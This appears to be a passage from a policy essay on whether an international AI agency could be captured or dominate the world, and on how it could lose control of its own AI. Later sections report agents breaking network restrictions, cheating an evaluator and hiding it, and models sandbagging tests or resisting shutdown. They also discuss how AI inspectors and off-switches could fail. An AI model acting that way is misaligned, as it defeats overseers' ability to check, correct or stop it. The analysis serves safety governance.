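A testing cluster would not make an agency dominant. If the agency kept a developer's model weights, it could misuse the model, but 1,000 chips could run only roughly 10,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each, while the developer could run two million. The large checking cluster is riskier, because a machine that can repeat a big training run can also train a new model. An agency could reduce that risk by dividing the cluster into small groups of chips with slow connections between them, the same restriction that Scher and Thiergart suggest for developers.

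The number of chips an agency owns is a poor guide to its other powers. An agency with an off-switch might own no AI and still be able to cripple a country's AI industry. But it could not replace what it destroyed, and it would have no superior AI to help it resist the countries it had harmed. The worst combination is an agency that builds frontier AI and can stop everyone else from building it, as in the second version of MAGIC.

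### Escaping the members

International agencies usually depend on their members for almost everything. Governments fund them, and host countries police their buildings. Their employees can also refuse an improper order or tell a newspaper about it, and AI could weaken this restraint in particular. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could do their work instead. It describes three dangers: leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves, someone could build in a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, or a small group could have sole access to the most useful systems.

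Their main concern is heads of state, generals and company executives, but the reasoning also applies to the director of an agency whose AI did most of its work. MacAskill and Hadshar add that the board of an AGI project would probably have the final say over whom the AI obeys. If so, a faction that won control of the board would also control the AI.

The agency's lack of territory would still be a serious problem for the director. Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of AGI developer to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and send in soldiers. An agency's data centres would be exposed in the same way until its AI could defend them. In the early stages, a host government taking over the agency therefore seems a bigger threat than a director breaking free of every government.

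MacAskill and Hadshar think other countries might restrain a single government's project by threatening war or withholding parts of the chip supply chain. If a project had a broad membership that included the chip-making countries, fewer outside countries could restrain it this way, so its members would have to do it from within.

### How likely is capture?

No one has a good estimate of how likely capture would be, but the risk accumulates over time. If a faction had a 1 per cent chance of taking control in any year, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 10 per cent over ten years and about 40 per cent over fifty. An agency meant to last for generations therefore needs much better protection against capture than a temporary one.

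Someone other than a dictator could also capture the agency. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that established AI companies could use central control of compute against their competitors, that academic and open-source research could suffer, and that corrupt officials could misuse a register of chips. The UN commission in Iraq was a partial example of such capture, since American agencies used its equipment to spy.

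Testing bodies can also hold too much power. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that centralised testing could become a bottleneck that favours companies with privileged access to it, and that the choice of tests reflects disputed judgements about which harms count. An agency that had to approve every model before sale could ruin a small developer by testing its model last. The paper recommends narrow mandates, openly constructed tests, a way to contest results, and a separation between testers and commercial developers. Those remedies look adequate for a testing agency, because even if a developer lost three months of sales, other developers and testers would remain.

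### Could the world recover?

Permanence is the hardest of the four claims to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone arguing that concentrated power would lead to a permanent loss of human control also has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correcting it fail.

If a testing agency is captured, its members can stop paying, ignore its results or found another one. Members of an inspectorate can expel its inspectors, as Iraq and North Korea did. A monopoly on superintelligence would be different because it could remove the usual ways in which bad governments end, such as soldiers refusing to fire, rival states helping the opposition, or successors quarrelling after a leader dies. AI soldiers might never refuse to fire, and a world government would have no rival states.

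The philosopher Nick Bostrom recognised this danger while making an influential argument for stronger world institutions. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom suggests that some future technology may destroy civilisation unless states can police individuals much more thoroughly and be made to cooperate with one another. He doubts that governments could wait until the danger was obvious. They understood the risk of nuclear war for decades and still achieved only limited disarmament, and the next technology might leave them only days or hours to act.

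Bostrom suggests a ban with inspections for a weapon that favours whoever strikes first. Alternatively, the global institution could keep its own nuclear arsenal, in case a state tried to build one in secret. An agency that held the world's most advanced AI would closely resemble such an institution. But Bostrom also warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or special interest captured that government, it might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

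Bostrom does not say which consideration matters more. His argument supports giving an institution only the power to settle disputes on which civilisation depends. That is a useful limit for an AI agency too, although even the power to prevent the worst AI disasters might be enough to dominate the world.

Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The disagreement matters because it affects how much danger from the agency is worth accepting. Suppose a world authority cut the yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent but added a 0.3 per cent yearly risk of permanent tyranny. Someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad should oppose the authority, because it would raise the total risk. If the original risk were 2 per cent and the authority halved it,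 with the same added risk of tyranny, that person should support it. Nobody can measure these risks well enough to settle whether the authority would be worth having.

### Compared with what?

Supporters of an international project reply that power over advanced AI will be concentrated anyway, and that one government or a few companies would be worse. MacAskill compares his project with three alternatives. In Forethought's account, it would restrain any single country better than an American government project would. It would be easier to set up than a UN project and less vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council, though less legitimate. However, he lists the concentration and abuse of power as a disadvantage of his proposal compared with well-regulated companies. Belfield makes a similar concession about his allied project, which he says would reduce the number of frontier projects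 from perhaps four to one.

MacAskill and Hadshar also argue for a project run by a group of democracies rather than by the whole world. They say that going from one ruler to 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project.

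This is a good argument against dictatorship, but it gives little support for stopping at nine founders. Those nine have about 760 million inhabitants, so more than 90 per cent of humanity would depend on promises from governments they cannot vote out. The number of people represented is also a poor guide to who makes the decisions, because one founder has most of the votes.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes an alternative in which one or more companies would develop AGI, the host government would regulate them, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares. He expects the company and the government to check each other, because each could block the other. He compares this with a nationalised American project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population. He estimates a Gini index (0 if everyone has the same, 1 if one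 person has everything) of about 0.96 for the American project and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership.

That is a small difference between two extremely unequal arrangements, and it measures wealth better than control. Bostrom's illustration includes some shares with one vote and others with 1,000. If just 1 per cent of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, that 1 per cent would have 91 per cent of the votes, so a very small group could be in charge even if ownership were widely spread.

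*Open global investment comparisons and critique*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, rates how much each model would concentrate power. The rating is "high" for a national project and for a jointly run laboratory like CERN, and "medium" for an Intelsat-style project and for the present situation. Bostrom's model is rated "low" with one company and "very low" with several. These ratings are partly the summary's own judgement. The summary also reports the criticism that Bostrom's model does little about misuse or rogue AI. Bostrom replies that governments could add rules for those.

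The reply that the alternatives are worse is therefore more convincing when the alternative is a single government's monopoly than when it is several regulated companies. Bostrom points out that his model is compatible with international bodies that set standards, monitor and enforce rules without owning the AI. An agency with testing computers and a right to inspect would fit that model well. The choice between a world monopoly and a national one arises only if AI progress is so fast, or competition so dangerous, that several developers cannot safely coexist.

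### Whose agency would it be?

Many people outside the rich countries expect an agency to preserve the existing distribution of power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes one comment that describes the global south as "incredibly vulnerable" to the centralisation of AI resources in the north. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that proposals to govern chips meet resistance from countries worried about American dominance. It also mentions research on a "Compute Desert" of countries with so little computing power that rules on chips give them almost no influence.

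*UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) criticises the UN, whose scientific panel warns that a handful of companies and countries control AI but also recommends spreading AI quickly with private investment and a Global AI Fund. McNeil objects that a country can build its own data centre and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud and OpenAI's models. If those companies also supplied the fund, it would increase access without giving anyone more control. An agency that tested models on donated computing power would likewise depend on its donors.

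McNeil wants institutions that redistribute control of computing power, which would require a stronger agency than any government has proposed. Critics who reject world authority, including the present American administration, want a weaker one or none. An agency cannot satisfy both sides by adjusting its voting shares. It might do better by giving poorer members rights they can use without American permission, such as requesting a test, seeing the full results and having their own experts repeat it.

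### One institution or several

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade, environmental and other treaties to examine how many institutions should govern AI. They did not assume that any of these institutions would own frontier compute.

They found two clear benefits in centralisation. First, a central body has more political power. The World Trade Organization became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. By contrast, the scattered environmental treaties worked against one another. The treaty protecting the ozone layer, for example, encouraged replacement chemicals that turned out to be strong greenhouse gases. Second, a central body is cheaper to take part in, which matters most to small states and campaign groups that cannot send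 experts to a dozen meetings.

The drawbacks of a central institution are slowness, brittleness and a trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent. The round of talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 per cent among 125 countries. A central institution may also fail to adapt once it exists, and a public failure could discredit better proposals. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement removed most of its binding obligations so that the United States would join, but the United States later left anyway.

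Cihon and colleagues see arguments both ways on whether a single institution would be easier for special interests to capture. Lobbyists could concentrate their efforts on it, and they cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. But powerful countries and companies can afford to send people to every forum, so having many institutions may favour them too. Governments can also move an issue to a friendlier forum, which may break a deadlock or weaken the rules. Separate institutions sometimes coordinate well without a central one.

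They conclude that the design matters more than the degree of centralisation, and that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They suggest periodic renegotiation, powers that expire, and a structure that can grow in parts. This supports starting an AI agency with testing and adding the dangerous powers separately, if at all.

### The director's emergency

A hypothetical agency runs an exclusive project with 200,000 chips, employs the world's AI inspectors and can slow everyone else's hardware. It allows others up to 10²⁵ FLOP per training run. The director then announces that inspectors have discovered a method that makes much smaller training runs dangerous. She lowers the limit to 10²⁴ FLOP for 30 days and says the evidence is too sensitive to share. The agency keeps its own chips running to study the threat. In those 30 days they could perform 2 × 10²⁶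 FLOP, 200 times the new limit for anyone else's training run.

She may be telling the truth, since a real emergency would look much the same on the first day. The members need to find out quickly without leaving the world unprotected.

An expiry date on an order helps only if the agency's head cannot renew the order herself. Suppose the agency's council has 20 member states. If the order lapses unless a majority votes to extend it, she needs 11 supporters to keep it in force. If it continues until two thirds vote to end it, she needs only seven, because the other 13 are one vote short of two thirds. Those seven could also block a two-thirds vote to dismiss her.

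The council also needs its own information. If every inspector reports only to the director, the council has to rely on her summary when it votes. She would find it harder to mislead the council if inspectors could report directly to all members, because she would have to deceive or silence the inspectors too. A court could demand the evidence in private, and *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on limiting AI-related power, recommends independent oversight bodies that can compel disclosure. But if the court took a year to decide, the agency could complete four 90-day training runs in the meantime, so the court would need the power to suspend the order within days.

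| Check | Would it stop her? |
|---|---|
| The order expires after 30 days | Only if somebody else must approve an extension |
| The council votes | Yes, if it has independent evidence and her allies cannot block it |
| A court reviews the order | Only if it can suspend the order quickly |
| Members dismiss her | Yes, if the staff and the AI then obey her successor |
| A minority of members can switch off the agency's chips | Yes, if the switches work and she cannot disable them |
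| The new limit also applies to the agency | It would not lift the order, but it would remove her advantage |

As a last check, an emergency limit should bind the agency's own data centres unless the council votes separately to exempt them. A director who really feared the new method would lose little, since she could ask for an exemption for defensive research with a stated amount of compute. The draft treaty of November 2025 doesn't need this check, because its technical body can tighten limits for 30 days but builds no AI itself.

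Dividing the agency would provide further protection. One body could inspect, another could judge, and a third could operate the off-switches. If a faction had an independent 10 per cent chance of capturing each body, its chance of capturing all three would be one in a thousand. This protection would mostly disappear if one government paid for all three or chose their leaders. Separation would also make the agency more likely to fail in a real emergency. If each body does its job nine times out of ten, all three will do so only about 73 per cent of the time.

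### Dismissing the executive

The European Coal and Steel Community, founded by six countries in 1951, is a useful precedent because its executive, the High Authority, had real power. The Authority could fine companies and collected its own levy on coal and steel production. A report for PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, noted that the Authority's nine members were to have no interest in the coal or steel business. An AI agency could likewise bar its leaders from owning shares in AI companies.

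The Community's treaty provided several checks on the High Authority. An assembly of 78 parliamentarians could force all nine members of the Authority to resign together. This required two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of the whole assembly. Governments and, in some cases, companies could challenge the Authority's decisions in a court. In its first judgment, in December 1954, the court annulled part of the Authority's rules on steel prices after France complained. The case took almost a year, although the court could suspend decisions while it reviewed them.

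The treaty also let the High Authority impose production quotas in a "manifest crisis", but only if a council of national ministers agreed. It asked to use this emergency power for coal in 1959, and the ministers refused. In 1980 they agreed to quotas for steel. The original order was due to expire the following summer, but governments kept renewing the system until 1988. So ministers could stop an executive from declaring an emergency, but an expiry date did little to end the quotas once many companies and governments had come to like them.

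The power to dismiss the executive can work without a final vote. The European Parliament inherited this power. In March 1999, investigators criticised the European Commission's handling of fraud and mismanagement, and the entire Commission resigned because it expected Parliament to dismiss it otherwise.

The power to dismiss an agency's director can also be used to capture the agency. In April 2002 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons dismissed its director general, José Bustani, after a campaign by the United States. The US government accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said that it wanted to stop him from bringing Iraq into the organisation, which could have led to inspections there. The vote was 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The European Coal and Steel Community's rule, which required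 two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members, would have protected him. The 48 votes were about 87 per cent of those cast for or against but well under half of the membership. An AI agency should adopt both requirements and give its director a hearing before the vote.

None of these European institutions could have used force to resist the governments that created them. The High Authority's members had no machines that would keep working for them after they were dismissed. If an agency has advanced AI, the effectiveness of a vote to dismiss its leaders depends on the technical arrangements for transferring control to their successors.

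### Limits on the agency's own AI

The draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI addresses part of this problem. According to Forethought, the members would constrain the AI's basic instructions so that it could not be loyal to any one person or country. The treaty would also be temporary, with a permanent arrangement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. Intelsat itself began under interim rules that let the United States dominate, and other countries later gained more influence. But satellites gave the United States no overwhelming military advantage in the meantime, whereas whoever had controlled AGI for five years would enter the new negotiations in a far stronger position than everyone else.

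An AI system could be secretly loyal to one person even if the agency's written rules forbid it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and giving several independent groups access to the most powerful ones. An agency could have outside experts examine the training data and weights, and let the council, the court and the inspectors use the same AI as the director. Wider access would create more opportunities for theft, so it is easier to recommend for an agency whose AI is no better than what companies already sell.

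The agency could also reserve certain jobs for people rather than AI, such as operating the off-switches, signing the inspection reports and approving any change to the AI's instructions. It could record every order where the director could not delete it. Those records would be difficult to check because, at the rate assumed above, even a 1,000-chip cluster could produce 500,000 tokens a second, about as much as 90,000 people could read. The overseers would need AI to help them, preferably from a developer that had no part in building the agency's own.

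## The danger of losing control of AI

An agency that builds or runs advanced AI could lose control of it, just as a company could. The voting rules and courts that restrain the people who run the agency cannot restrain an AI system that has stopped doing what those people want. The agency makes the world safer only if it lowers the risk of losing control instead of moving that risk from companies to itself.

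### What happened in 2026

On 21 September 2026, the day of the Finnish-Norwegian Call, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts on its own.

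Between May and July, agents that OpenAI was training and testing on hacking tasks got past network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No person directed the individual steps. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period the panel examined.

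The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, draws the immediate lesson that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity, and the more serious one that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. A careful agency could avoid the first problem, but it would have the second as soon as it used the same training methods.

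In May 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, published a study of AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable models. The study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Greater ability does not solve this problem. The UN panel's brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, explains that an agent with the wrong goal pursues it more effectively when it is better at planning.

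However, the damage was limited. Scientific American reported that the intruder reached several credentials and a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets. One expert it interviewed thought better planning could have limited the breach, though he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says that such a loss could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years, but that is a judgement about future systems. The incidents prove only that agents can escape their operators' control for days.

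The Hugging Face break-in happened during training and testing. In July, agents also acted against real people during testing by AISI, a public institute with no product to sell. An agency that took over the testing of dangerous abilities would also take on some of this risk, even if it never built a model.

### Fewer developers and less hurry

A single project would have no competitors to rush it, could stop when it found a problem, and would leave thieves with fewer places to steal from. The first of these arguments has the most theory behind it. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins.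 Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

Suppose two teams both know that one is 0.3 ahead, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without risking defeat by a runner-up that takes no precautions. At that level, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If each team valued a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader could choose 0.6, and the chance would fall to 40 per cent. With no rival, the leader could choose 1.

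Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information can increase the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. An agency whose inspectors report on everyone's progress could therefore make the danger worse. It might do better to publish whether developers are following the rules, but not how far each has got.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three competing companies, using figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period of rapid progress lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40 per cent. If the chance at full speed were only 25 per cent, the same rules would cut it to 10 per cent. The inputs are judgements, so the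 results are not forecasts, but in the model the assessors and the cap reduce the risk without merging the companies. In every case the paper reports, removing the contest between companies closes most of the gap between racing and coordination when it is the first step taken. A merger would remove the contest, and a binding promise to share the winnings might too.

A better argument for a single project is that it would be freer to pause. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines a hypothetical project run by the US government, without taking a position on whether it should exist. She points out that such a project could set one list of danger signs that would require it to stop, without worrying that a less careful competitor would overtake it. Companies do worry about this. Anthropic's safety policy, as she describes it, let the company lower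 its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

But a national project still has foreign competitors. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival. Forethought adds that a project founded to beat China might be politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even if it had a bigger lead. A project would be free to stop only if it included its main rivals or if a ban really bound them.

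The security argument is weaker. A single project has fewer systems to defend and could get government protection, but Forethought expects it to attract earlier and more serious attacks. If it were much bigger than the separate projects would have been, it might also have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought mentions a middle option where several projects continue but need a central body's approval to train much more capable AI. An agency with that power could order a pause without building anything.

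### The exemption objection

A ban on advanced AI that exempts one laboratory makes sense only if that laboratory can do safely what others cannot. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that no laboratory can, because nobody knows how to build superhuman AI safely. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares an international AI laboratory to a collaboration of alchemists, who cannot turn lead into gold however well they work together. The institute's draft treaty of November 2025 allows no such laboratory.

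The objection applies wherever the training limit is set. If models just above the limit are safe, governments will want to build them too, and will ask why only the laboratory may. If those models are dangerous, the laboratory needs knowledge that nobody else has. A treaty can give it money, time and freedom from competition, but those help only if the problem can be solved before the laboratory builds something dangerous. Governments may also accept a limit with no exceptions more readily than one that exempts a laboratory they do not control.

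Supporters can reply that the laboratory would not build stronger models until it could prove them safe, as in the plan for MAGIC. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that its leaders would keep to this rule, because they would have to refuse thousands of proposals over decades while their own scientists promised that relaxing it would lead to a cure for cancer. If the laboratory received 4,000 dangerous proposals and had a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly approving each, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be 98 per cent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the laboratory could wrongly approve no more than about one in 78,000.

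Yudkowsky and Soares also point to two disasters of 1986. The operators at Chernobyl went ahead with a safety test after three earlier attempts, and NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after three delays in quick succession. They argue that another postponement would have been embarrassing in both cases. These examples are vivid but weak evidence, because people remember the launch that exploded and forget the many that NASA called off in time. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are less confident about institutions than about AI.

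The objection is decisive if they are right about the technical problem. But if careful developers can make the risk small, the number of developers and the care each one takes matter a great deal.

### Five developers or one?

Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and any one disaster would harm everyone. The chance that at least one developer causes a disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. A single project that replaced all five would be safer only if its own risk was below 9.6 per cent, so it could be more than four times as dangerous as any one of them and still reduce the overall risk.

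All these numbers are only an illustration, and the answer changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Total risk with five developers | A single project is safer if its risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Racing raises each developer's risk to 5% | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| Half of each developer's risk comes from a mistake they all share | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| All of it does | 2% | 2% |
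| The ban leads to one secret rival with a 5% risk | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| The ban leads to one secret rival with a 10% risk | 9.6% | Impossible |
| The single project builds three larger models in turn | 9.6% | 3.3% for each model |

Racing between developers is a reason to prefer a single project, but a weaker one if the developers make the same mistakes. If all five use the same flawed training method, they will tend to fail together or not at all, so removing four of them does little to reduce the risk. METR's study suggests that several developers share at least some failures, though it does not show how many.

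A secret rival can be worse than several legal developers because it has to hurry and cannot ask outsiders for help. If the rival's risk of losing control is 10 per cent, the world is slightly worse off than before even if the official project is perfectly safe. An exclusive project therefore needs good inspection to detect rivals before it needs computers. In the example, a one-in-two chance that such a rival existed would add about 5 percentage points of risk, which would be tolerable only if the official project's own risk stayed below 4.9 per cent.

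The last row is a reminder that danger comes from models more than from organisations. One project that takes three risky steps may be as dangerous as several that take one step each. A project with everyone's chips could also take bigger steps, as MacAskill intends his project to do. If the members use their freedom from competition to go faster, they lose much of the safety they merged to gain.

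The example leaves out the help other developers might give. One of the five could find a flaw and warn the rest, or have an AI strong enough to oppose one that had escaped, which is why Bengio wants several laboratories. If there were only one project, nobody else would have a comparable system.

Someone persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares might think that each developer had a 90 per cent chance of causing a disaster. With five developers, the total risk would be 99.999 per cent. Merging them into one would only lower it to 90 per cent, so the only good choice would be to build nothing. Centralising reduces the risk by the largest proportion when each developer's risk is already small, but that is also when regulating several developers is most likely to be enough.

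### Inspectors that rely on AI

An agency that builds no AI would still need to use AI to search data-centre records and grade other models' work in tests. If that AI misses or hides something, the inspectors may certify a dangerous project as safe.

Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can tell when someone is testing them and may deliberately do badly, which would make a dangerous model look weak. dpa-AFX reports that some of the agents in the OpenAI incident "sacrificed" themselves for the group. Nobody has shown that an AI inspector would protect the AI it was inspecting, but an agency would be unwise to have a model inspect copies of itself.

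Using a second AI from another developer helps less than one might expect, because the two can share blind spots. Suppose each system misses 1 per cent of violations. If their errors are independent, both will miss only one violation in 10,000. If half of each system's errors come from a shared blind spot, both will miss about one in 200, so adding the second system only halves the error rate.

Inspectors could plant false records to measure an AI's error rate. If the AI finds all 100 planted violations, the inspectors can be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 3 per cent of similar violations. But an AI that recognised the planted records could report those violations and not the real ones. The agency should therefore keep some checks that don't use AI, such as counting chips and reading power meters. People should also read a random sample of the records the AI passed.

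Humans need to do more checking as AI does more of the work. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that research running 30 times faster could need 30 times as many hours of review, or more. A project that 25 people can oversee now would then need 750. She recommends a hard limit on how much AI may speed up the project's research, so that people can still follow it. An agency could write the same limit into a licence for other developers, though compliance would be difficult to verify.

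### Switches and chips as targets

AI systems, like governments and thieves, might attack an off-switch. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* says the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 noted that AI systems in laboratory tests have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The systems did not need to fear death to do this, because a system pursuing any goal will usually fail to achieve it if somebody turns it off.

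A licence that expires is harder for an AI system to defeat than a shutdown command. The system can defeat a shutdown command just by blocking or delaying a message, but to keep running after its licence expires, it has to forge a new one or trick somebody into issuing it. The computers that issue licences should therefore not use AI, and the people in charge should not take advice from the system whose licence they are renewing.

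Hastings-Woodhouse would disconnect the project's data centres from outside networks, to make it harder for anyone to steal the model or for the model to escape. This rules out a remote off-switch, so in her design the president can order a halt but a designated person on site has to carry it out. An international project would also have to choose between full isolation and a remote off-switch, and the off-switches in Intelsat for AGI and the IOCCR would be hard to combine with full isolation. Several member states could keep their own staff beside the power supply, each with a telephone line not connected to the computers. This would protect better against an AI system than against a host government, whose soldiers could remove the staff.

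An escaped AI could use large numbers of chips to run more copies of itself. The activity of OpenAI's agents had already extended to one of the company's research clusters. At the rate assumed earlier, an agency's 10,000-chip cluster for checking training runs could run about 100,000 copies of a large model, over 80 times the number of agents in the OpenAI incident. If the cluster were used only for checking, the agency could switch it off between jobs and would not need to connect it to the internet. A reserve of computing power for member states would be harder to protect, because its users would need to connect to it.

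### Keeping the option to stop

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a centralised project keep open, from the start, the option of giving up on building AGI quickly if its leaders find good evidence that they cannot do it safely. To make that option realistic, she would have the government develop ways to verify an agreement with other countries, so that it could propose a joint halt. She would also separate the people who estimate rivals' progress from the people building the AI. Scientists on the Manhattan Project later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious.

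Any member of the technical staff could order an immediate stop to a training run. One designated person would carry out the order, and that person would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever ordered the stop might have to justify it in writing within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, so a saboteur could halt training only briefly.

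The project would also stop at fixed points: before training, after the main part of training, before staff used the model internally, and before it got access to new systems or data. At each point the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. A board of technical experts would have to approve the case by more than a simple majority. A law would give the board power over technical safety only, so it could halt the project but not decide how to use the AI against other countries.

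The rule about safety cases partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares, because the project stops unless enough people vote to continue, so nobody has to find the courage to halt it. On a board of nine that needed six votes to continue, any four members could stop the project. But the members could all rely on tests that the model had learned to pass, and governments could appoint only optimists. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing people who have studied catastrophic risks from AI, since many machine-learning researchers have not.

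The project would report to its leadership at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed ability, and each time the computing power behind the model grew by a set factor. By her account, OpenAI's rules in 2025 called for new tests each time computing power doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. If computing power grew 64-fold, these rules would lead to six, three and two rounds of tests, respectively. A cautious project would choose doubling, though this would mean more interruptions.

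An international agency could adopt most of this design, with a treaty in place of the American law. It would be harder to let every employee stop the work, because some would be on loan from governments that might want to delay it. It would also be harder to separate safety from strategy on a board appointed by states. Hastings-Woodhouse also accepts that nobody can yet write a watertight safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A project that followed her rules strictly would therefore have to pause, perhaps for years, while its members paid for chips it could not use for the next model.
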